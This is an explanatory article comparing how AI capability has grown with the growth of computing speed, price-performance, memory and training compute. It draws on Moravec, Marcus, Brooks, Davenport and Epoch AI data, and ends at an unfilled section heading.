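# Whether AI Capability Grows Exponentially, Compared with Computing and Memory

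## What is being compared, and what "exponential", "linear" and "flat" mean

Since the 1940s computers have grown faster, cheaper and larger in memory by a roughly constant factor every few years. Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to get machines to do things that normally take human intelligence, runs on those computers, and people have argued for decades about whether it has improved at anything like the same pace. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, put the puzzle plainly. Why had there been so little progress towards general AI, meaning a machine with the flexibility of a human mind, "despite the spectacular increases in memory and CPU power"? (The CPU is the chip that does a computer's general-purpose calculation.)

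The systems Marcus had in mind are long obsolete, but the puzzle remains. It is difficult partly because engineers can measure a computer's speed in operations per second, while there is no agreed unit for progress towards a flexible mind. A claim that one has advanced faster than the other therefore depends on what the speaker is counting.

### Hardware, resources, algorithms and capability

People arguing about the pace of AI tend to conflate the hardware, the resources people spend on AI, the algorithms, and what the finished systems can do.

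Hardware means the machines on sale, measured by their speed, price and memory. Resources are the money people put into AI and the computing time it buys. Hardware can improve while resources shrink, and in *Power and Presence* the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) describes thirty years in which this happened. AI researchers had defence money and $10,000,000 supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1,000,000 machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing got cheaper about as fast as the budgets fell, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) to run on in both 1960 and 1990. Moravec rates this as barely the power of an insect's brain. After that the budgets could hardly fall further, and the power of ordinary AI machines rose to 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997.

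These are round numbers, and Moravec makes an exception for computer chess, which large computer companies backed. But if he is roughly right, comparing the AI of those decades with the best computers of the time means comparing it with machines that most AI researchers did not have.

"The computing power available to AI" can mean more than one thing. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer is supposed to drive progress. If it is the median researcher's, he pointed out, a funder could greatly speed up AI by firing nearly everybody and giving supercomputers to the few who remain. If it is the largest machine available to any AI researcher, then Moravec's thirty-year stall may not be the right series to use, because it describes typical programs.

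An algorithm is a set of rules by which a computer processes data and performs a task. Programmers of early AI wrote most of the rules by hand, while developers of current systems mostly rely on training. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units in which every connection has an adjustable strength, and run examples through it. Whenever the output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error. The result is a trained model. Bart Kosko (2015), in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, gives a very simple example of a trained network that outputs 1 for a picture with your face in it and 0 for a picture without it. A language model is a model trained on large amounts of text, and people use it to write, translate or summarise text or to produce computer code.

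Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in this process. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

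Better algorithms can do the same job with less compute, so they need to be considered separately. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. More hardware cannot explain that kind of gain. Kosko's title implies the opposite about the field as a whole, that the algorithms are old and the progress came from computers. People have tried to measure how much each has contributed.

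Capability, finally, is what a system can do and how well it does it under given conditions. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so that they can compare one system with another or with last year's. Benchmark tasks stand in for real work, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a test.

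Marcus's puzzle looks less like a paradox when the four are considered separately. A faster chip helps AI only if someone buys it for AI and has an algorithm that can use it, and even then the gain may not show up on the test people are watching.

### Why perception became a test case

In this dispute, perception means recognising speech, images and whole scenes, such as turning sound into words or a camera's brightness values into "a cup on a table". It has been a test for AI almost from the start. Seymour Papert (1966) proposed in *The Summer Vision Project*, an internal memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that summer workers build a significant part of a visual system. He hoped the result would be a landmark in pattern recognition.

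The programs were to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list. In the timetable in *The Summer Vision Project*, the July scenes would hold only non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August the workers would go on to more difficult surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

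That timetable is why perception matters here. In Hanson and Moravec, Moravec argues that perception was a hard problem because most human intuitive skill is unconscious. It had looked easy because a small child can find a cup. The founders of AI had copied the conscious part of thought, which people can report as steps of reasoning, but the unconscious part needs enormous amounts of calculation and stored knowledge. If he was right, perception should need unusually large amounts of computing power, and the effect of decades of faster chips should be clearest there.

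Perception, unlike reasoning, also has a biological yardstick. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the human retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to about 100 million MIPS. The retina estimate is a fair comparison of like with like. The whole-brain estimate relies on a guess that the rest of the brain does about as much useful calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina.

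Moravec also listed what vision programs could do at each level of computing power. At 1 MIPS they could track a white line, at 10 MIPS they could follow complex patches of grey, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. This led him to the strong claim that AI improves at the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. In his view, machine perception had kept up with the computers it ran on. People on the other side of the argument treat perception as the prime example of an ability that did not keep up, and they can still point to failures. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed counting the objects in an image among the simple-looking tasks that leading systems struggle with.

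### Exponential, linear and flat

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant factor in each equal period, though in ordinary speech "exponential" often just means "fast". A quantity grows linearly if it grows by a constant amount in each period. It is flat if it shows no improvement larger than the noise in the measurement.

Exponential growth can be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten uses the example of a bank account that pays 1 percent a year. The growth is exponential because each year's interest is proportional to the balance, but the balance takes about 70 years to double. This doubling time is constant for a true exponential. It is about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and 18 months at 60 percent, the rate Felten gives for the speed and capacity of computers. Felten points out that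 exponential growth is common in nature and in economies, but the rate for computers is remarkable.

Here are three made-up quantities that all start at 1. The measurement error on the flat one is 0.1 either way.

| Year | Flat | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Doublings so far in the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
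| 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 11 | 32 | 5 |

The linear quantity is ahead for the first five years. It adds 1 every year, which is a gain of 100 percent in the first year but only 10 percent in the tenth. The exponential quantity grows by about 41 percent every year, which adds 0.4 in the first year and 9.4 in the tenth. Somebody who saw only years 0 to 4 would find it hard to tell the two apart, and would probably expect the linear quantity to stay ahead.

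If *t* is time in years, the linear quantity is *a* + *bt* and the exponential quantity is *a* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>, where *a* is the starting value, *b* is the amount added each year and *T* is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of the exponential quantity is log<sub>2</sub> *a* + *t*/*T*, which is a straight line when plotted against time. For a quantity that starts at 1, this logarithm is the number of times it has doubled, shown in the last column of the table as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

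A logarithmic axis does this conversion on a chart. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 31 to 32. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 16 to 32. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exponential growth* (2016) gives the example of a start-up company with $1,000 of sales in its first year and sales that double every year, reaching $2,048,000 in the twelfth. On an ordinary axis, the first six years all lie in the bottom 2 percent of the chart and look close to zero, while on a logarithmic axis all twelve points form a straight line.

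On a chart with years along the bottom and a logarithmic scale up the side, exponential growth is a straight line. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is getting shorter. Moravec found this when he plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards. If the line bends towards the horizontal, the doubling time is getting longer. Linear growth also has this shape, because its percentage gains keep shrinking.

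### The knee that is not there

A pure exponential has no "knee", the point where people often say a long flat stretch gives way to a steep climb. If the doubling series in the table continues for another decade, it rises from 32 in year 10 to 1,024 in year 20, and every value in that decade is 32 times the value ten years earlier. The second decade, drawn on a chart whose top is 1,024 instead of 32, therefore has exactly the same curve as the first. Year 10, which was at the top of the first chart, is 3 percent of the way up the second, in what looks like the flat part.

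The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he first posted in 2006. His target was the idea of a coming "singularity", a moment when technological change becomes so fast that nobody can see past it. Kelly's answer was that an exponential seems about to shoot upwards from whatever point the chart happens to end at. He borrowed a set of drawings by Philip Winston in which the steep part goes flat each time the chart runs on for another ten years. (Kelly also discusses charts with both axes logarithmic, where a straight line means something other than exponential growth. Winston's drawings are the part that carries over.)

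Kelly goes on to call the singularity meaningless, but the absence of a knee doesn't show that. A curve without a knee can still reach levels that matter a great deal. A quantity that doubles steadily will pass human performance in some particular year, and the world may look very different afterwards.

An exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so being "in the flat part of the exponential" can't explain AI's slow early decades. Two other explanations are defensible. The measurements may have been too coarse to detect the growth. If the table's measurements could be off by 5 units either way, the exponential would count as flat for its first five years, even though it grew by 41 percent a year throughout. Or the growth rate itself may have changed, as we would expect from Moravec's account of computer power shrinking and then recovering. In that case, the record as a whole is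 not a single exponential.

### Three positions and four questions

Marcus holds that AI has lagged behind its hardware, with chips improving exponentially while perception, algorithms and general ability stayed nearly flat or rose only linearly. Others hold that AI capability is itself growing exponentially and merely looked flat while it was small. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil making a similar point, that people expect the latest rate of change to continue when "technological change is exponential". Still others hold that exponential growth in inputs produces linear gains, so each further step of the same size requires a constant multiple of the inputs used for the previous one.

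Bengio and colleagues provide evidence for both of the last two camps. They report that the length of software task AI systems can complete four times out of five had been doubling about every seven months for six years. They also warn that keeping up the same rate of improvement will take ever-larger investments. These findings are compatible. If the exponential column of the table is money spent and the doublings column is ability gained, ability grows linearly while spending grows exponentially. Measured on another scale, the same ability might grow exponentially too.

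Four questions divide the camps:

- Has machine perception really lagged behind computing, or does it only seem so because people find seeing and hearing easy?
- Do algorithms improve more slowly than chips, or faster?
- How much of the shape of the curve comes from the choice of measure, given that a score out of 100 cannot keep doubling and the length of a task can?
- How much can early data show about whether growth is linear, exponential or the start of an S-curve, which begins almost like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling?

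## How fast computing and memory have grown

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. Most of these components are transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. People who compare AI with Moore's law usually mean something broader, that computers keep getting faster and cheaper.

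The speed of chips, their price and the amount of memory that comes with them have each changed at a different rate, some far more slowly than Moore's law. A buyer therefore can't infer any of the three from a transistor count.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years and rises 58-fold in a decade, which is somewhat faster than the transistor count has grown.

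Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thought she had found a long slowdown hidden by the sixty-year average. For a couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years, but in her newer figures a tenfold drop took about twelve years. This means the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling every 3.6 years instead of every 1.2.

Grace's data were poor, as she pointed out. She used Wikipedia's figures for the theoretical speed of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once and now do most AI work) and speed records from a benchmark called Passmark. A chart covering many decades can still show the trend even if points are wrong by a factor of a thousand, because the total rise is ten or fifteen powers of ten. Over a few years, a much smaller error can hide all the progress. Grace called her conclusion tentative,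 though she doubted that the choice of measures explained the slowdown.

Later estimates show faster growth. In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, gives a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years for those that researchers use for machine learning. The general figure is based on chips released between 2006 and 2021, a period that includes the years Grace found slow, so differences in measurement probably explain part of the gap.

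Epoch AI has since weighted each AI chip by its sales, and found that the average dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, the same as the sixty-year average. But price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then by nearly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Because the data cover only three years and include one large jump, they are weak evidence that the growth is exponential.

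A longer comparison from the same analysis is more reassuring. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is also 49 percent a year.

Calculation per dollar depends on profit margins as well as engineering. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about two and a half times as much calculation per dollar as the average AI chip. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI bases the cost of Google's chips on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

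### Chip speed and memory

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years.

That is faster than Moore's law, but it includes a gain that Nvidia will struggle to repeat. Neural networks still work with rounded numbers, so a chip can store each number in 16 binary digits (bits) instead of 32 and do more operations at once. Nvidia built this into its chips in 2016, and a year later it added tensor cores, circuits designed to multiply and add blocks of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the combined gain at roughly tenfold. Eighteen years at the fitted rate is 12 to 13 doublings, and the tenfold gain accounts for a little over three of them. The remaining nine or so amount to one doubling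 about every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. Epoch AI's doubling time for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 2.3 years, is close to this. Chip makers have since gone down to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but they can't keep removing bits indefinitely.

Memory grew much more slowly than speed. Capacity, the amount of data a GPU's memory holds, doubled every 3.29 years. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to or from that memory each second, doubled every 3.41 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that memory capacity per dollar of the whole GPU grew by only 9 percent a year. This is an imperfect stand-in for the price of memory, which they don't give separately, because the GPU's price also covers the processor.

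The "Factor in ten years" column of this table shows what each trend would amount to over a decade at a constant rate.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time (years) | Factor per year | Factor in ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | From 1975 | 2 | 1.41 | 32 | Moore's revised forecast |
| Computing per dollar, long run | Six decades | 1.7 | 1.5 | 58 | Genewein and colleagues |
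| Computing per dollar, CPUs and GPUs | Recent years as of 2017 | 3.6 | 1.21 | 7 | Grace |
| Computing per dollar, GPUs in general | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 16 | Epoch AI |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 1.49 | 54 | Epoch AI |
| Peak 16-bit speed per GPU | 2007–2025 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 127 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory capacity per GPU | 2007–2025 | 3.29 | 1.23 | 8 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
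| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 2007–2025 | 3.41 | 1.23 | 8 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory capacity per GPU dollar | 2007–2025 | 8 | 1.09 | 2.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

Every row shows exponential growth, but the rates range from a little over 2-fold to more than 100-fold per decade. Any comparison of AI with "computing and memory" therefore depends on which row is used.

The GPU rows are averages over Nvidia's whole data-centre range. Memory capacity on its fastest chip of each year rose from 16 gigabytes in 2017 to 270 in 2025, doubling about every two years. Those chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor. The fastest chips also became more expensive, with launch prices rising by about 23 percent a year from 2007 to 2025.

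### The memory wall

A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it. An AI chip keeps a model's weights, the adjustable connection strengths of the neural network, in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of computers. HBM is a fast form of it. The processor also has a little memory of its own, but a large model doesn't fit there. When a language model writes text, the chip therefore works like this:

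1. It fetches a block of weights from DRAM, together with intermediate results that it saved while processing the earlier text.
2. It multiplies and adds these numbers, saves the new intermediate results and goes on to the next block.
3. After the last block it puts out one token, which is a word or part of a word.
4. For the next token it starts again at the first block and fetches all the weights once more.

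The chip can fetch one block while it calculates with another, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace.

If a hypothetical model with 30 billion two-byte weights runs on an Nvidia H100 chip for a single user, the chip must read all 60 billion bytes of weights for each token. Epoch AI lists the H100's memory bandwidth as about 3.3 trillion bytes per second and its peak speed as about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Reading the weights therefore takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are busy for about one three-hundredth of the time, and the user gets at most 55 tokens per second. Doubling the bandwidth would raise that limit to 110, but making the arithmetic ten times faster would not change it.

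The name for this problem is the memory wall. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, trace the term to the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee, who warned in 1995 that processors and memory were both improving exponentially but at different rates. The gap between two such curves also grows exponentially. Gholami and colleagues give these rates for the twenty years before their paper:

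| Quantity | Growth every two years | Factor per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed of server hardware | 3.0× | 1.73 | 60,000× |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 1.26 | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth (data moved between chips) | 1.4× | 1.18 | 30× |

The ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth thus rose 600-fold. The interconnect row matters because developers often split a model that is too big for one chip across several, which must then exchange data over links that have improved even more slowly than memory. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which run to 2025, peak 16-bit speed per unit of memory bandwidth was still growing by 32.5 percent a year, compared with about 37 percent in the older figures. The gap is still widening, though a little more slowly.

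How much this matters depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. In the H100 example the intensity is 1, but the chip would need about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by running two small language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel server processor. The models are about the same size and need a similar number of operations. BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, so it can use each weight many times per fetch, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time. GPT-2 was much slower at every text length they tried.

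They ran one request at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2. A company that serves hundreds of users together can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This doesn't help with the saved intermediate results, because each conversation has its own. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that these results can take up as much memory as the model itself. It concludes that memory is still the main constraint, and that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic. Memory makers are also working to increase bandwidth, and the new HBM4 generation doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits.

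Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Better chips, more chips and longer training

Training compute has grown much faster than any of the chip trends. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4 to 6. At 5-fold a year, compute doubles about every five months. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the most of any run in Epoch AI's data.

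Chips that double in speed every year and a half can't by themselves make training compute grow 5-fold a year. Training compute is the product of three main things: the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew by a factor of about 1.62 a year. Together, these account for growth of about 2.3-fold a year, so the rest must come mostly from using more chips.

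| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.62 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Longer training | 1.4 | 0.49 | 21% |
| More chips (the remainder) | 2.2 | 1.14 | 49% |
| Total | 5 | 2.32 | 100% |

This is a rough calculation, because the chip figure covers 2007 to 2025 and developers don't all switch to a new chip when it comes out. In its own breakdown, Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth to the number of chips, or 48 percent when it looks only at the top five models. It estimates that longer training contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Chips may also be running closer to their peak speed, but Epoch AI left this out because it had usable data for only 22 models and found a small trend.

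The number of chips appears to have grown more slowly when measured from individual training runs. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google system trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on 16,384 in 2024. That is growth of 46 percent a year. But this estimate uses only two runs, and Google trained Gemini Ultra on more chips than Meta used, though it didn't publish the exact number.

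The split looks even more uneven when measured in dollars. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, on top of the 1.5-fold yearly gain in the computing each dollar buys. Over ten years, the gain in price-performance multiplies compute by 58, and the extra spending multiplies it by about 9,500. In the decades Moravec described, by contrast, AI budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper.

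It matters a great deal whether a critic says that AI has lagged behind chips or behind the compute used to train it. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a dollar buys 58 times as much after a decade, while the largest training run, growing 5-fold a year, uses about ten million times as much.

Some of this growth can't last. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. The overall supply of chips is growing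 more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Buying more AI chips means buying more memory, which was in short supply in 2026. Memory was already the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed at 13 or 14 percent. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used more than 90 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that manufacturers produced in 2025, and the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing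 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth came from shipping more chips, since the bandwidth of each chip was growing much more slowly.

Manufacturers responded by moving their most advanced production lines to HBM and server DRAM, which left less supply for other buyers. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after rising by 45 to 50 percent the previous quarter. The shift also affected phones and laptops, even though demand for laptops was weak.

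By the third quarter, worldwide DRAM revenue was up 369 percent from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments were up only about 4 percent, so the average price of the memory shipped had risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier instead of falling.

The shortage also changes how much computing a given budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47 percent of the total in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If the companies spent 100 in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the amount left for everything other than memory and storage would fall from 105 to 95. Spending on processors, buildings and networks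 combined would therefore drop by about 9 percent in 2027, even with total budgets at a record. These are forecasts, and 68 percent is an extraordinary share. But if they are even roughly right, growth in spending will be a poor guide to growth in compute for a while.

Memory price rises had slowed by the end of 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a TrendForce forecast of a 10 to 15 percent rise for the fourth quarter. Even so, Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM over the following two to three quarters. TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), start with a rise of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter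 and fall to between 0 and 5 percent in each of the last two. Compounded over the year, the forecasts give a further increase of between 8 and 31 percent.

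## The view that AI has lagged behind its hardware

Critics who say that AI has lagged behind its hardware don't usually deny that machines have become much better at particular jobs. In his 2015 essay, Marcus granted "exponential advances in narrow-engineering applications" such as chess, route planning and rough translation. But he saw "scarcely more than linear progress" over five decades in strong AI, meaning machines that really think.

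### Marcus's argument

Marcus compared the phone assistants of 2015 with ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the mid-1960s, and judged them only modestly better. At the long-run growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, a dollar bought roughly 400 million times as much computing in 2015 as in 1966. If that increase produced only a modest improvement, a shortage of computing was probably not what held AI back.

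He gave no series of measurements, so "linear" here loosely means "slow". A modest gain over ELIZA in fifty years, taken literally, is closer to no growth than to linear growth.

Marcus considered three ways researchers might eventually solve AI. They might only need bigger and faster machines, a view he attributed to Kurzweil. They might need better learning algorithms or more data. Or they might first have to understand what evolution built into the human brain.

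Marcus bet on evolution, largely because the alternatives had produced limited results. Decades of faster chips had led to software that could tell people when a film was on, and better learning and big data had led to translation programs that reused human translators' work without any sign of thought. One celebrated system had needed 10 million video frames to learn to detect a cat seen from the front, and Marcus thought it was still a long way from understanding what a cat is. People can make sense of the world from far less data. He explained this by "priors", assumptions about the world that evolution supplies, so that a child doesn't have to learn them from examples. If he is right, a system without the right priors could process huge amounts of data and still lack common sense. In 2012 he had written in *The New Yorker* that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon,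 making a similar point about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

This argument by elimination rules out bigger machines because of their record up to 2015. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program had no more computing power in 1990 than in 1960, so AI researchers benefited little from faster hardware for thirty years. The largest increase in computing power came after Marcus wrote. If training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grew about 12 million-fold between 2015 and 2026.

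### Brooks on "exponentialism"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and founded iRobot, instead criticizes the assumption that something that has been doubling will keep doubling. In a 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, he called this "exponentialism" and wrote that many people suffer from it.

An exponential grows in proportion to its present size, as Felten's bank account does. Brooks also explained exponentials by their rate of change in his slides for *Technology and Other Trends*. If *N* is the quantity and *k* is a constant, then d*N*/d*t* = *kN*, and *N* doubles every 0.69/*k* years. The doubling time stays constant only while *k* does, so anyone who forecasts an exponential should be able to say what keeps *k* constant.

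Moore's law had a mechanism of this kind. A digital circuit only has to register whether a charge is present, so a small charge works as well as a large one. Engineers could therefore halve the size of a component repeatedly without changing what the circuit computed. This stops working when a component holds so few electrons that quantum effects take over, and Brooks thought silicon chips had reached that point by 2017.

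Brooks saw nothing comparable in AI. Deep learning took 30 years to develop and then suddenly improved many applications, but he called this an isolated event. He expected more such events, but no law determines how often they will come. On this view, AI advances in steps of unpredictable size and timing, so a growth rate fitted to the last step is little help in predicting the next.

People who think AI capability grows exponentially can reply that scaling laws now provide some of the missing regularity. These laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus answers that they are only empirical observations, like Moore's law. That comparison also supports his opponents' view, because Moore's law held for about 50 years by Brooks's count, although the doubling time grew longer.

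Brooks illustrates the danger with the iPod, Apple's music player. When he was raising money for his laboratory, he showed sponsors how much storage they could get in an iPod for $400 or less. It rose from 10 gigabytes to 160 gigabytes in 2007, which is four doublings. His 2017 essay dates the 10-gigabyte model to 2002, but the date is 2003 in MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004), where he first used the example, and Inverse gives 2003 too. That one year makes a large difference to the forecast:

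| Date of the 10-gigabyte iPod | Doubling time to 2007 (years) | Forecast for 2017 (gigabytes) | Top iPhone in 2017 (gigabytes) | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 163,840 | 256 | 640× |
| 2002 | 1.25 | 40,960 | 256 | 160× |

Brooks's own forecast is 160,000 gigabytes, which matches the 2003 date. Both forecasts were far too high, and the iPhone cost much more than $400. He argues that growth stopped once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos, because there was no longer an economic reason to add more. Inverse also mentions the role of flash memory, the chip-based storage that phones use.

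The iPod example shows why it is risky to extrapolate from four doublings. It is weaker evidence about AI, because iPod buyers had enough storage, while companies in 2026 were buying AI chips as fast as manufacturers could find the memory for them. The example also doesn't show that AI has improved linearly so far, and Brooks doesn't claim that it has.

Exponential growth can also continue and still be too slow to matter. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives the example of quantum computers, which people hope will break internet encryption by splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. In 2001 the largest number a quantum computer had factored was 15, which has four binary digits. By late 2024 the record was 35 binary digits, a gain of 31 doublings in 23 years. The smallest numbers in the encryption Brooks discusses have 1,024 binary digits. He estimates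 that reaching that size at this rate could take another 500 years, though simple division gives over 700.

### Davenport's "linear technology"

Thomas Davenport, who studies how companies use data, makes the claim most bluntly in the International Institute for Analytics' *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*. He argues against Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and which counts a technology as exponential if its power or speed doubles each year or its cost halves. Davenport writes that researchers had been working on AI for over 60 years, and that an exponential technology would have conquered the world by then.

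He has a good case under that definition. Sixty yearly doublings multiply a quantity by about 10<sup>18</sup>, and it is hard to think of a measure of ability on which AI had improved that much. But the argument doesn't rule out slower exponential growth. Felten's bank account, growing at 1 percent a year, grows exponentially but wouldn't double in 60 years.

Davenport then explains why he thinks progress is linear. AI supports individual tasks, so a company needs many projects before its overall performance changes. Most organisations lack the training data, and people with the right skills are scarce. Deep learning was still at an early stage. Language software often needed a "knowledge graph", a map of facts and how they relate, which was slow and expensive to build.

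Language models have largely removed the last obstacle, since they learn from ordinary text. Most of the others slow companies' adoption of AI, and would do so even if the systems were improving exponentially. Davenport's survey evidence is also about adoption. In 2017 the consulting firm Deloitte found that 76 percent of American executives familiar with AI expected it to transform their company within three years. The number fell by 20 percent the following year, but Davenport thought the executives were still too optimistic, because the internet had taken a decade or more to transform companies.

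Brooks's 2017 essay supports him on this point. It describes factories that still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and a large manufacturer of such equipment that aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. This is good evidence that new technology spreads slowly through the economy, but not that it improves slowly.

### The tests Marcus named

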